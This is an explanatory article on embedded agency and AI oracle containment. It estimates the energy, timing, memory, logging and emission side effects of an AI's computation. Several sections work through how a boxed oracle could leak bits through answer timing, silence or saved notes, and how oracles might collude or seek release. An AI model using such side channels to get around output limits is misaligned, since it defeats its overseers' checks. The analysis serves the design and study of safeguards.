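# Computation as action: the physical effects of an agent's thinking and the limits of an output boundary

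## What does it mean to say that thinking is an action?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations, works out what to do and then does it. "Thinking is an action" means that working out what to do also affects the world in which the agent will later act. A computer draws current, gives off heat, takes time and overwrites its memory as it computes. Most formal models leave these effects out and attach consequences only to what the agent does afterwards. The phrase is sometimes also used for a stronger claim about what an agent could do with these effects. They matter in practice to people who design safeguards for AI systems. One long-standing proposal is to let a system affect the world only through its answers, and anyone who writes such a rule has to decide how to treat the heat the computation gives off and the time it takes.

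### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the best-known statement of the background problem, introduces it with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may press a button to find out which game he is in, but he never has to think about himself or how his brain is working, because nothing on the screen depends on that. In a turn-based game, he could think about a move for an hour and the game would not change.

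Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of pieces as everything else in it. Demski and Garrabrant summarize this as "Emmy is the universe poking itself". She has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment. Because she is smaller than that environment, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei dualistic because they are outside their environment and connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is a physical part of the environment it acts on. It does not need a robot body to be embedded, since even a program that only prints text runs on a chip in a building.

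The purest dualistic agent in the literature is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI keeps in play every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the ones with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An environment program $q$ counts towards a given course of events if

$$U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$$

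In the equation, a universal computer $U$, given the program $q$ and the agent's actions $a$, produces the observations $o$ and the rewards $r$. Only the agent's actions enter $q$. The equation has no term for how long AIXI deliberated before an action or how warm it became. It could hardly have one, since AIXI is uncomputable and no machine could run it.

Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an embedded agent:

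- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- its parts are similar to those of the environment.

They warn that the four overlap heavily. The first bears most directly on safeguards, and their argument for it concerns copies. A world much larger than the agent may contain a second machine with the same code and the same experiences. Whatever Emmy Model 1 decides, Emmy Model 2 decides as well. Whether Model 1 should count the movements of both robots as her output, or only her own movements, depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

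The problem also arises without any copies. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes a hypothetical AI system that learns what its operator wants from keyboard input. A cat sometimes walks across the keys, so some of the input doesn't come from the operator, and the operator also expresses a good deal that never reaches the keyboard. According to the essay, nothing in the world contains all of a person's output and nothing else. One commenter replied that people can always set up a channel but can't guarantee that nobody tampers with it. That reply addresses input from the cat but not what the operator expresses outside the keyboard. The second problem is the one that matters for a machine, because securing its screen against tampering doesn't stop it from also affecting its surroundings through the noise of its fan.

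The first mark does need a qualification, because an embedded agent can have clean channels if the world around it has the right layout. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, state a layout that is sufficient. One example of the kind of world they have in mind is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a patch of cells. Some hold its internal state, $\Theta$, some are its inputs, $X$, and some its outputs. Now look for the cells around the interior whose present colours help to settle what the interior will be $k$ steps later, and call them $b^k(\Theta)$. If for some $k$

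$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

then the input cells are the interior's only point of contact with outside influences over that time. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that exchanges observations and actions with an environment it only partly sees. Alexei's picture is then correct even for somebody in Emmy's position.

Real computers do not obviously meet the condition, because room temperature, supply voltage and occasional cosmic rays can affect the interior without passing through the keyboard. The condition also covers only influences on the interior, not its effects on the outside. In the Game of Life, neighbouring cells can affect each other, so if an outside cell can affect an interior cell at the next step, the interior cell can also affect the outside cell, whatever the agent writes in its output cells.

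### One function, many runs

The rule that pairs every whole number with the right answer to the question "Is this number prime?" is a mathematical function. It pairs 91 with "no", because 91 is 7 times 13, and this pairing is the same in every place and at every time.

Two programs can compute the function in different ways. The first tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops at the first one that divides the number evenly. For 91 it stops at 7, after six divisions. The second tries every number from 2 to 90 before reporting a result, which takes 89 divisions. Both print "no", but on the same machine the second takes longer and uses more electricity. A run is one physical execution of a computation, on a particular machine at a particular time, and these two runs differ even though the programs compute the same function.

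Many philosophers hold that mathematical objects exist outside space and time, where, as the essay *Is computation abstract or concrete* explains, they have neither causes nor effects. On this view, a mathematical function cannot warm a room, although running a program that computes it can. *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics* (Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini, 1999) goes further and treats even a mathematical proof as a physical process, so that how far we can rely on it depends on what we know about the physics of the computer. The argument here needs only the weaker claim, made in *Quantum Computation*, that running a program "always entails the motion of some physical system".

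*Functional architecture a definition* (2018) defines a pure function as one that always returns the same output for the same input and has no side effects. A programmer can replace a call to a pure function with its answer anywhere in the code without changing the program's results, so programmers have good reason to ignore the run itself. But the replacement changes how much electricity the computer uses. In programming, "side effect" means a change to the state of the program, such as a new value in a variable that other code reads. In the wider sense that suits a machine, a side effect of computation is any change that a run makes outside the system other than through the content of its output.

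*Functional Side Effects*, a short essay on decision theory, extends the programmers' term "side effect" in a similar way and argues for doing so. It describes two programs that each simulate you for an hour and then output 0. One spends the hour torturing the simulated you, and the other tries to give the simulated you whatever it values. If you would rather someone ran the second, you care about something that isn't in the output. Commenters objected that this has little to do with side effects as programmers know them, and the writer later regretted the word but not the idea. The example persuades only readers who accept that a simulated person can suffer. Comparing two runs that produce the same output but different electricity bills would make the same point without that premise.

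### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak thesis is that thinking has physical effects, and hardly anyone denies it. According to *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, the physicist Rolf Landauer often pointed out that computers are physical systems and computations are physical processes, subject to the laws of physics.

Some writers see little point in distinguishing an agent from its environment. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) describes the mind as part of the environment and thinking as changes in the environment's state. In a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises, the environment computes the agent and may produce a new one at every time step, and the agent is its own action. This may well be right as a description of physics, but it gives little help to an engineer deciding which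 of a machine's physical connections to leave in place.

The strong thesis is that an agent can choose its thoughts for the sake of their physical effects. This does not follow from the weak thesis. The weak thesis is true of a pocket calculator, which warms very slightly with every sum, but the calculator has only one way of adding and cannot choose between computations. Being able to choose is not enough either. A chess program that controls its own clock may spend extra minutes on hard positions to find better moves, without the warmth of the room playing any part in the decision. The strong thesis requires a system that selects among computations with different outside effects, and whose selection responds to those effects. When a system would do that is a separate question that measuring heat cannot settle.

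Philosophers usually use "action" to mean something an agent does for a reason. By that standard, only the strong thesis makes the outside effects of thinking part of an action. On the weak thesis alone, they are more like the effects of digestion, which an agent doesn't produce for a reason.

If only the weak thesis is true, thinking can still cause trouble. A card player whose hands shake when she holds good cards gives away information even if she doesn't mean to.

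### Oracles and the output channel

An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Its output channel is the one place, such as a register, a file or a screen, through which its designers intend it to influence anything.

Limiting a very capable system to a screen is attractive because people can read what appears there, hold it back, or restrict what may appear. Nobody can list in advance everything that such a system might do with robot arms, a bank account and a network connection.

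In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output, $e$, that would lead its keepers to release it. An oracle that can output anything will pick $e$, so they restrict it to a list $L$ of permitted answers that excludes $e$. In the extreme case, $L$ contains only "yes" and "no", and it is highly unlikely that either word will get the oracle released.

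The bits in an oracle's output have to be counted strictly. Suppose that nobody trusts a message longer than five bits, and that the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest, unless somebody can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. Otherwise the two may collude by giving answers that are safe separately but dangerous together.

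They also propose the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system grades its answer and no human ever reads it, so it gains nothing by writing to persuade. Both designs assume, as Armstrong and O'Rourke say openly, that the box is perfect and the system affects the world only through its answers. If that assumption fails, $L$ is no longer a complete list of what the system can do to its operators. For example, operators who never read the counterfactual oracle's answer could still see how long it took.

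### A yes/no question on one chip

Take about the smallest oracle that would still be worth building. It runs on a single accelerator, the kind of specialised chip that data centres use for AI, and the chip draws 700 watts for as long as it works. An operator types in a question with two possible answers. The system may put "yes" or "no" on the screen at any time from 1 to 60 seconds later. (A real chip's power draw moves up and down with the work it is doing. A constant 700 watts leaves the duration as the only thing that changes the energy bill.)

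Suppose that "yes" appears after 40 seconds. On a dualistic description, all that has happened is that one of two words has crossed the channel. Someone who took instruments around the building would also find other physical effects of the computation.

- The chip has used 28,000 joules, and nearly all of that energy is now heat in the chip, the coolant and the room.
- The fans may have sped up, in which case the room was louder for a while.
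- Many memory cells hold new values. Some of these are leftovers from intermediate steps, and they stay until something overwrites them.
- If the server keeps a log, the log has a new line with a start time and a finish time.
- The switching currents in the chip have given off faint radio noise.
- Any other job in the queue for the accelerator has started 39 seconds later than it would have after a one-second answer.
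- The operator has sat through a 40-second wait, and may have drawn a conclusion from it.

The operator's wait is a problem for anyone who relies on a list of two permitted answers, because "yes" after 2 seconds and "yes" after 40 seconds are the same entry in $L$, yet a person with a watch can tell them apart. The longer wait isn't evidence that the system chose 40 seconds because someone might time it, since the question may have been hard.

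## What does a computation change besides its output, and by how much?

The chip in the yes/no example draws 700 watts, the rated power of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, according to *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025). A watt is one joule per second, so answering after 1 second uses 700 joules and answering after 60 seconds uses 42,000 joules, or 11.7 watt-hours. In a sealed room of 50 cubic metres whose walls absorbed no heat, the longer run would warm the air by about 0.7 °C and the shorter one by about 0.01 °C.

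A server uses more power than its accelerators do. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a whole server with two graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator), in which the GPUs drew only 55 to 59 per cent of the power. The rest went to the ordinary processors, the fans, power conversion and other parts. At that ratio, a server with one 700-watt GPU would draw roughly 1,200 watts in total. Luo and colleagues tested only one server, though, and the ratio depends heavily on a server's other components.

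### The least heat a computer can give off

Better engineering could remove most of this heat, but not all of it, at least in a computer that erases information. As *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023) recounts, Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

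Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1 before, so two possible starting states of the cell become one. The laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system, because the initial state can in principle be worked out from complete knowledge of the final one. Information about whether the cell held 0 or 1 must therefore remain outside the cell, in the motions of the surrounding atoms.

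We can use entropy to express this in joules. A system's entropy is $k$ times the natural logarithm of the number of states it might be in, if all are equally likely. The cell goes from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by $k \ln 2$. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat $Q$ flowing into surroundings at temperature $T$ raises their entropy by $Q/T$, so $Q$ must be at least $kT \ln 2$.

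Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. A NAND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, takes two bits and returns one, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs give an output of 1, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs hold 2 bits of information and the output holds about 0.81. Overwriting the inputs therefore loses about 1.19 bits and dissipates at least $3.4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* adds to this Landauer minimum a further energy loss that depends on how far the gate's initial condition is from the one it would eventually settle into.

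Real hardware uses far more energy than the bound. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) puts the energy to switch a bit in current chips at $10^{-17}$ joules, about four orders of magnitude above the bound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives a higher range for switching a gate, from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-13}$ joules, or between 35,000 and 35 million times the bound. Moving data takes even more energy, with about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ joules needed to fetch one bit from main memory, nearly two billion times the bound. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the smallest estimate of the gap, three orders of magnitude, by pessimistically assuming that every one of a processor's 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit with each computation.

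According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, the only way around the bound is to compute reversibly on circuits designed to waste almost no energy when they switch. In a reversible computation, the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. A machine that works this way gives off less heat, but it needs more memory to keep the intermediate results that an ordinary machine throws away, or more time to undo them.

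Landauer's bound implies that the oracle always gives off some heat when it thinks on ordinary hardware. The bound does not help predict how much, since 700 joules would be enough for about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ erasures at the bound.

### What a query to an AI model uses

The best figure for a commercial service comes from Google's own measurements of the machines behind its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which the 700-watt chip would use in 1.2 seconds. This figure includes ordinary processors, idle machines held in reserve and cooling, but not training or the user's device. A narrower count, like those in earlier studies, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The median prompt also consumed about 0.26 millilitres of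 water, mostly for cooling.

Other published figures for a short exchange are close to this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what he had counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message uses around 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

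Long reasoning increases the energy a query uses. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires a new round of computation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, often thousands of tokens that the user never sees. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft estimated that an ordinary query with a median of 300 output tokens uses 0.31 watt-hours, and one with a median of 5,000 uses 3.91 watt-hours, about thirteen times as much. These estimates come from simulations rather than meter readings. They assume that a server maintains its speed however long the text grows, which Oviedo and colleagues say probably leads them to underestimate the energy used by long queries.

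*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, counting only the GPUs, a chat response used 184 joules on average and a response to a hard problem with reasoning on used 4,625. The problem-solving responses used about twenty-five times as much energy because they were about ten times as long and each token also used more energy.

That comparison changes the question as well as the amount of thinking. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) kept the questions, hardware and model weights fixed and only switched the thinking mode on or off. Across 44 pairs, thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, and in eight pairs the model scored worse with thinking on. Their limits on output length cut off 17 per cent of responses with thinking on and 3 per cent with it off, so uncapped thinking would probably have used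 more energy. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the energy ratio ranges from 1.7 to 14.3, but the comparison is between reasoning models and different non-reasoning models of only roughly similar size.

The 3.7 figure is the most useful of these numbers for estimating how much energy extra thinking uses, because nothing else changed. It is still an average, and a model may reason at length with thinking mode off. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, took 178 kilojoules with the mode off and 313 with it on. Energy use less than doubled because the model wrote about 6,000 tokens even with the mode off.

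Those last figures are also much higher than Google's. At 313 kilojoules, one competition problem uses as much energy as 360 median Gemini prompts. Length explains part of the difference. Another part is that Luo and colleagues ran the problems one at a time, whereas a commercial server works on many requests at once and divides the energy of running the machine among them. On the same server, the energy per token was about 30 joules for a lone maths problem and 0.92 joules with chat requests arriving at 16 a second. The oracle has its chip to itself, so the lone maths problem is the closer comparison. When the same model worked as a coding agent, repairing software over many steps, it used about 2,989 kilojoules per task, or 71 times as much as the oracle's 60-second run.

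### Waiting, and other people's jobs

A longer run makes people wait. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look up financial data, switching on reasoning raised the median time for OpenAI's model from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds. Claude and Google's models slowed down by about a fifth, but they were already slower without it. With reasoning on, every model took between 25 and 45 seconds. Reported token counts rose by at most a fifth, even for OpenAI's model, so waiting time is a poor measure of how much a model has written.

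While a language model processes one request, the machine has less capacity for others. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to recompute them for the next one. This store, called the KV cache, sits in the accelerator's memory and grows with each token, taking up space that other requests could use. Chung and colleagues found that one GPU running Qwen 3 32B could handle up to 512 chat conversations at once but only 128 long reasoning problems.

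The crowding gets worse as the texts grow. In the longest runs by Yang and Armour, the number of requests a machine was working on fell to 19 to 37 per cent of its initial level, while the GPUs still drew 78 to 94 per cent of their initial power. Tokens near the end of a long output therefore used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. Requests that no longer fit have to wait or go to another machine. In the yes/no example, the longest answer delays the next job by 59 seconds more than the shortest.

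### Memory that later runs read

The KV cache is also the largest thing that most runs write. Take a model with 64 layers that stores, in each layer and for each token, eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers at two bytes a number, which are plausible dimensions for a model of some 30 billion parameters. It writes

$$64 \times 16 \times 128 \times 2 = 262{,}144$$

bytes per token, or about 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens of thinking. When the run ends, the server marks this space as free. The old values stay there until another request overwrites them or somebody cuts the power, but if the software works properly nothing reads them again.

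Some of the data a run writes does reach later runs. A server may keep part of the KV cache so that a new request that opens with the same text can reuse the stored results. The later answer then takes less time and energy to produce, and is the same apart from small numerical differences. Yang and Armour emptied the cache between benchmarks. Otherwise, results left over from one could have lowered the energy reading of the next.

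Agents that work in many steps usually keep a history, so each new call to the model reads the text from earlier calls. If every call adds the same amount of text, the total the model reads grows with the square of the number of calls. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) describes the same growth for teams in which every agent reads all the others' output. The measured energy grew more slowly, with an exponent of about 1.25 on a lightly loaded server, because reading takes less energy than writing. Even so, a stray remark in an early step slightly increases the energy used in every later step and may change what the agent does there.

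Saved notes can extend a computation's effects much further. Suppose the oracle keeps a notes file. On Monday an operator asks whether a pump is safe to restart. The screen shows "yes", and the system adds a line to the file about how this operator phrases her questions. On Tuesday another operator asks about a valve. The new run reads the file and answers "no" where it would otherwise have answered "yes". Both screens showed only permitted answers, but Monday's computation changed Tuesday's answer without passing through any output to a user. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend counting the bits in an answer, but that count leaves out the file. Monday's answer carried one bit, while a one-megabyte file holds eight million.

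Logs usually have less effect, since most exist for engineers to read. They have more if a developer trains a later model on them. The logs then help set that model's weights, which shape every answer it gives, including answers to people who had nothing to do with the original run.

We can compare how lasting these changes are by how hard they are to reverse. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) treats a change as irreversible in proportion to the time and energy needed to undo it, so smashing a glass jar is much more irreversible than opening it. Deleting a notes file takes milliseconds if somebody knows it is there, but removing one record's influence from a trained model may require retraining the model without that record.

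### Radio emission and wear

A wire in a chip carries a brief current whenever its voltage flips between 0 and 1, and changing currents emit radio waves. Which wires flip depends on the data, so the emission does too. The emitted power is tiny. United States rules for equipment sold for home use allow a field of at most 500 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away, at frequencies above 960 megahertz. A device at this limit that radiated evenly in all directions would emit about 75 nanowatts in each frequency band tested, roughly a ten-billionth of the chip's 700 watts. This figure comes from a legal limit, not a measurement of an accelerator, and equipment for data centres falls under looser limits. The waves exit a building in well under a microsecond and leave almost no trace unless a receiver picks them up.

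Computation also wears out hardware, and the wear builds up slowly and permanently. Current gradually shifts the metal atoms in a chip's wiring, repeated heating and cooling strains the joints, and the cells in a solid-state drive survive only a limited number of writes. If an accelerator lasts five years, a 60-second run uses about one part in 2.6 million of its life. A typical one-terabyte consumer drive is rated for about 600 terabytes of writes, so saving a one-megabyte note uses about one part in 600 million of that.

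Hardware matters more financially than these fractions suggest. Yang and Armour estimate that the accelerators for a given workload cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 and their electricity $500 to $1,700 a year. Spread over five years, the hardware costs $4,800 to $6,800 a year, several times the power bill. Not all of that cost is wear, since a chip also loses value while idle.

### Which effects depend on the thinking

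A side effect is content-dependent if it varies with what the system is thinking, and content-independent if it doesn't, as with a fixed power draw. Only content-dependent effects carry information about the thinking, and they do so whether or not anybody reads it. One can tell which kind an effect is by changing the question the system is given, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the effect changes.

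Energy turns out to be a mixture. In the measurements by Luo and colleagues, the server used 29.80 joules per token on the AIME problems with thinking on and 29.75 with it off, a difference of less than 0.2 per cent. The ordinary processors drew between 340 and 342 watts however many chat requests arrived. The number of tokens, on the other hand, rose by 75 per cent with thinking on. So the rate hardly depended on the thinking, and the total did, because the thinking decided how long the run lasted. (These are averages over many problems, and they could hide small differences from one token to the next.)

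The coding agent's power use was less steady. Its two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and about 150 while it waited for a command or software test to finish, so anyone with a power meter could have seen when the agent stopped writing and started running a tool.

| Effect | Typical size | How long it lasts | Does it vary with the content of the thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
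| Energy and heat | 700 to 42,000 joules in the yes/no example; 864 joules for a median Gemini prompt; 313,000 for a competition problem run alone | The heat disperses within minutes or hours | The total does, mainly through the length of the run; the power varies much less during steady writing |
| Elapsed time | 1 to 60 seconds in the yes/no example; 25 to 45 seconds in *FinRetrieval* with reasoning on | Nobody gets the time back | Yes |
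| Working memory | About 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens | Until another request overwrites it or the power goes off | Yes |
| Caches that later requests use | Up to the size of the working memory | Until the server needs the space | Yes |
| Histories, notes and logs | Kilobytes to megabytes | Until somebody deletes them | Yes |
| Records reused in training | Kilobytes to megabytes per run | As long as anyone uses the resulting model | Yes |
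| Load on shared machines | 59 seconds' extra delay in the yes/no example; room for 128 requests instead of 512 | Until the queue clears | Yes, mainly through the length of the run |
| Radio emission | About 75 nanowatts per band at the US limit for home equipment | Under a microsecond, unless a receiver records it | Yes |
| Wear on hardware | One part in 2.6 million of a five-year life for a 60-second run | Permanent | Slightly, mainly through the length of the run |

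## Is "only the output counts" a well-defined rule?

Someone who says that only an oracle's output counts may mean that the oracle affects the world only through its answer. They may mean that the oracle's objective is to value only what happens through the answer. Or they may mean that its designers should check only the answer.

"Only the output counts" is false as a description of a system's effects. The oracle that takes 40 seconds to put "yes" on the screen also turns 28,000 joules into heat and keeps another job waiting. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a perfect box, which is a reasonable way to isolate one problem but doesn't show that anyone can build such a box.

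The objective doesn't depend on the description, because a system with large side effects could still value only what its answer brings about. But such an objective gives no weight to anything else, so although the system has no reason to heat the room for the sake of heating it, it also has no reason to limit its side effects. Suppose that the oracle scores a point for a right answer, and that 2 seconds of thinking give it a 90.0 per cent chance of being right and 60 seconds give it 90.1 per cent. It will take the 60 seconds, because its score doesn't count the extra 40,600 joules or the longer delay to the next job.

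The objective must also specify which consequences came through the answer, and sometimes there is no single right way to do that. Suppose an operator asks whether a pump is safe to restart. If the answer appears after 2 seconds, she restarts the pump with probability 0.1 after a "no" and 0.9 after a "yes". A 40-second wait makes her doubt either answer, so the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.6. Going from a quick "no" to a slow "yes" therefore raises the probability by 0.5. If we change the word first, the word adds 0.8 and the wait then subtracts 0.3. If we change the wait first, the wait adds 0.2 and the word then adds 0.3. An objective that counts only the effect of the word has to use either 0.8 or 0.3, and the physics doesn't determine which.

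The rule for designers is much easier to state. Somebody compares what is on the screen with the list $L$ of permitted answers and blocks anything not on the list. This works the same way whatever the system values, but it leaves all other effects unexamined. If Monday's run writes a note that changes Tuesday's answer, both answers pass the check as long as they are on $L$. Whether the check protects anyone therefore depends on a further claim about the unchecked effects.

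### Where the output ends

When the system answers "yes", designers could call any of several stages the output. The word starts as a pattern of voltages in a register, a small store inside the chip. The server copies it to main memory, may write it to a disk, and sends it along a cable in a data packet. The monitor turns it into light, and the operator reads it and forms a belief about the pump.

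The choice changes what the rule covers. The register holds one bit, but the packet also has an arrival time and may have spare fields that could hold other data. On the screen, the same word can appear in a different place or font. The operator's belief depends on everything she has noticed, including the noise of the fans.

Moving the output boundary further along this path means that designers who check the output check more, but it also gives more freedom to a system whose objective covers only its output. If the output is the operator's belief, the objective permits the system to influence her with fan noise, because that counts as influence through the output. Designers who rely on both the check and the objective therefore do better with two boundaries. They can treat one bit in the register as the only permitted influence and still inspect the packet and the screen.

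### The time of an answer, and its absence

The oracle may answer at any time from 1 to 60 seconds after the question. If an observer can tell apart moments 10 milliseconds apart, there are about 59 / 0.01 = 5,900 times at which the answer could arrive. Each can go with either word, which makes 11,800 distinguishable messages, and

$$\log_2(2 \times 5{,}900) \approx 13.5$$

An answer that carries one bit according to $L$ can therefore carry up to about 13.5 bits, of which 12.5 come from its timing. A hundred such answers can carry up to about 1,350 bits rather than 100, enough for a sentence or two of plain text.

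This is an upper bound, and a real system may fall well short of it. To reach it, the system would have to control its finishing time to a hundredth of a second, the network would have to add no random delay, and the observer would have to know what each time meant. A system that needs 50 seconds to find the right answer also has fewer times left to choose from. The bound isn't very sensitive to the precision of the observer's clock, though. An observer who can only tell one second from the next can still distinguish 59 times, so the answer can carry 6.9 bits. With a clock accurate to a millisecond, the answer can carry 16.8 bits.

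These bits use up the allowance that a limit on answers is supposed to enforce. If five bits is the longest message anyone trusts, a yes/no answer uses one and leaves four for timing, enough for 16 distinguishable moments nearly four seconds apart. Holding every answer until the sixtieth second would remove the timing bits, but every question would then take a minute to answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also count silence as an answer, including a blank in their list of permitted answers for when the oracle produces no output. The yes/no oracle then has three possible outputs and can carry about 1.6 bits, even if every answer arrives at the same moment. A blank also needs a deadline. After 30 seconds of silence, the operator can't tell whether an answer is still coming, but she already knows that none has come so far. Even at the deadline, she can't tell from the silence whether the system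 chose the blank or crashed.

### What to compare the answer with

To say what effect an answer has, we have to compare the world with one in which the system didn't give it. Researchers who measure an agent's impact often use the null action, the option of doing nothing, as this baseline. A robot arm does nothing by staying still. But a system that thinks may have computed for a minute before sending no answer, so it has done nothing only at the output.

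How much energy counts as an effect of computing the "yes" that appears after 40 seconds depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an idle chip, we count only the energy used above what the chip would have used while idle.

| Baseline | Energy used in the baseline | Energy counted as an effect of the 40-second "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The same run, but nobody sees the answer | 28,000 joules | None |
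| The system runs until the deadline and returns a blank | 42,000 joules | A saving of 14,000 joules |
| The system never starts | None | 28,000 joules |
| The system fails to start and the operator tries again | 28,000 joules, slightly later | None, apart from the change in timing |
| A simpler system answers after 1 second | 700 joules | 27,300 joules |

The first of these baselines would leave the energy out of the comparison even if the run had used a thousand times as much. A baseline in which the system never starts does count the energy, but it also counts every other effect of having the system.

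Rubi and Johannes discuss a similar set of baselines in an essay for the alignment research programme SERI MATS. They ask which world a counterfactual oracle should predict if its own answer is not to influence the outcome. The original proposal is to hide the answer, but operators who want to know it will probably ask again in other words, and the second answer may give away the first. If the oracle instead predicts a world without itself, people in that world would have a reason to build one and ask it the question. A world in which nobody can build any oracle avoids this problem, but it is so unlike ours that predictions about it may be of limited use. Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities, which keeps the imagined world close to the real one but requires somebody to choose the replacement.

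In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) define the baseline as a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They concede in a footnote that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, unless the definition also excludes further attempts.

### Armstrong's "no back channels" design

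Stuart Armstrong made the most careful attempt to turn the objective into mathematics. He began in 2012 with a measure of an AI's impact and developed the work further in 2013. *Reduced impact AI* imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it if someone could work out where to aim. A superintelligent AI is to supply the coordinates, do nothing else and turn itself off. The AI isn't confined to a box, so its objective has to limit what it does.

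Armstrong starts from a sufficient condition for having little impact. If people look 50 years later and can't find any evidence that someone existed, that person probably didn't change much. To apply this to the AI, he makes it start only if an event $X$ happens, such as an electron travelling down a wire. The wire is slightly noisy, so there is a tiny chance that $X$ doesn't happen and the AI never runs. Whether the AI ever existed then becomes a question about an electron, and anyone who understands the physics can work out what would follow in each case.

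Next, take a slice of the future 50 years from now, thick enough that nothing can reach the sixtieth year without crossing it. Let $S$ be all the information in that slice, the positions and velocities of every particle, with some noise added. Let $B$ be what was known about the world before the AI started. The ratio

$$\frac{P(S \mid X, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, B)}$$

compares how probable that future is if the AI ran and if it didn't. A ratio near 1 means that the future holds almost no evidence either way. $P$ here stands for the judgement of an ideal reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory. The AI can't carry out that calculation, so it uses its own more limited judgement to estimate what the ideal reasoner would conclude.

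An AI that only kept this ratio low would do nothing useful. Armstrong therefore gives it a goal $U$, scored between 0 and 1, and exempts one channel from the penalty. If $O$ is the content of the output channel, the AI chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E'(U \mid a) - \lambda\, E'\!\left(\frac{P(S^a \mid X, O^a, B)}{P(S^a \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}^a, B)} \,\middle|\, a\right)$$

where $E'$ is the AI's own estimate, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the superscripts show that the output and the future depend on the action. Both halves of the fraction now take the message as given. If the message explains everything about the future that the AI changed, the ratio is close to 1 and the penalty is as small as it can be. Vaporising a comet costs the AI nothing extra so long as it does so only by sending coordinates.

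The lower half has to include a way for the message to exist if the AI never ran. In Armstrong's version, the output wire is in that case connected to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations type the same message by chance. This is extremely unlikely for a long message, but that doesn't matter, because the formula only covers what else would be true if it happened. The tilde in $\tilde{O}$ means that the gas alone typed the message. Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with pointing out why this is necessary. Without it, a reasoner who saw a sensible message and knew that $X$ had failed would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched on the AI.

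A simplified case shows how the penalty works on the effects of thinking. Suppose that the only possible trace of the AI is an entry in an electricity record. With probability 0.99 the entry is there if the AI ran, and with probability 0.01 it is there for some other reason if the AI didn't. Averaged over what the record might show if the AI ran, the ratio is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 98$$

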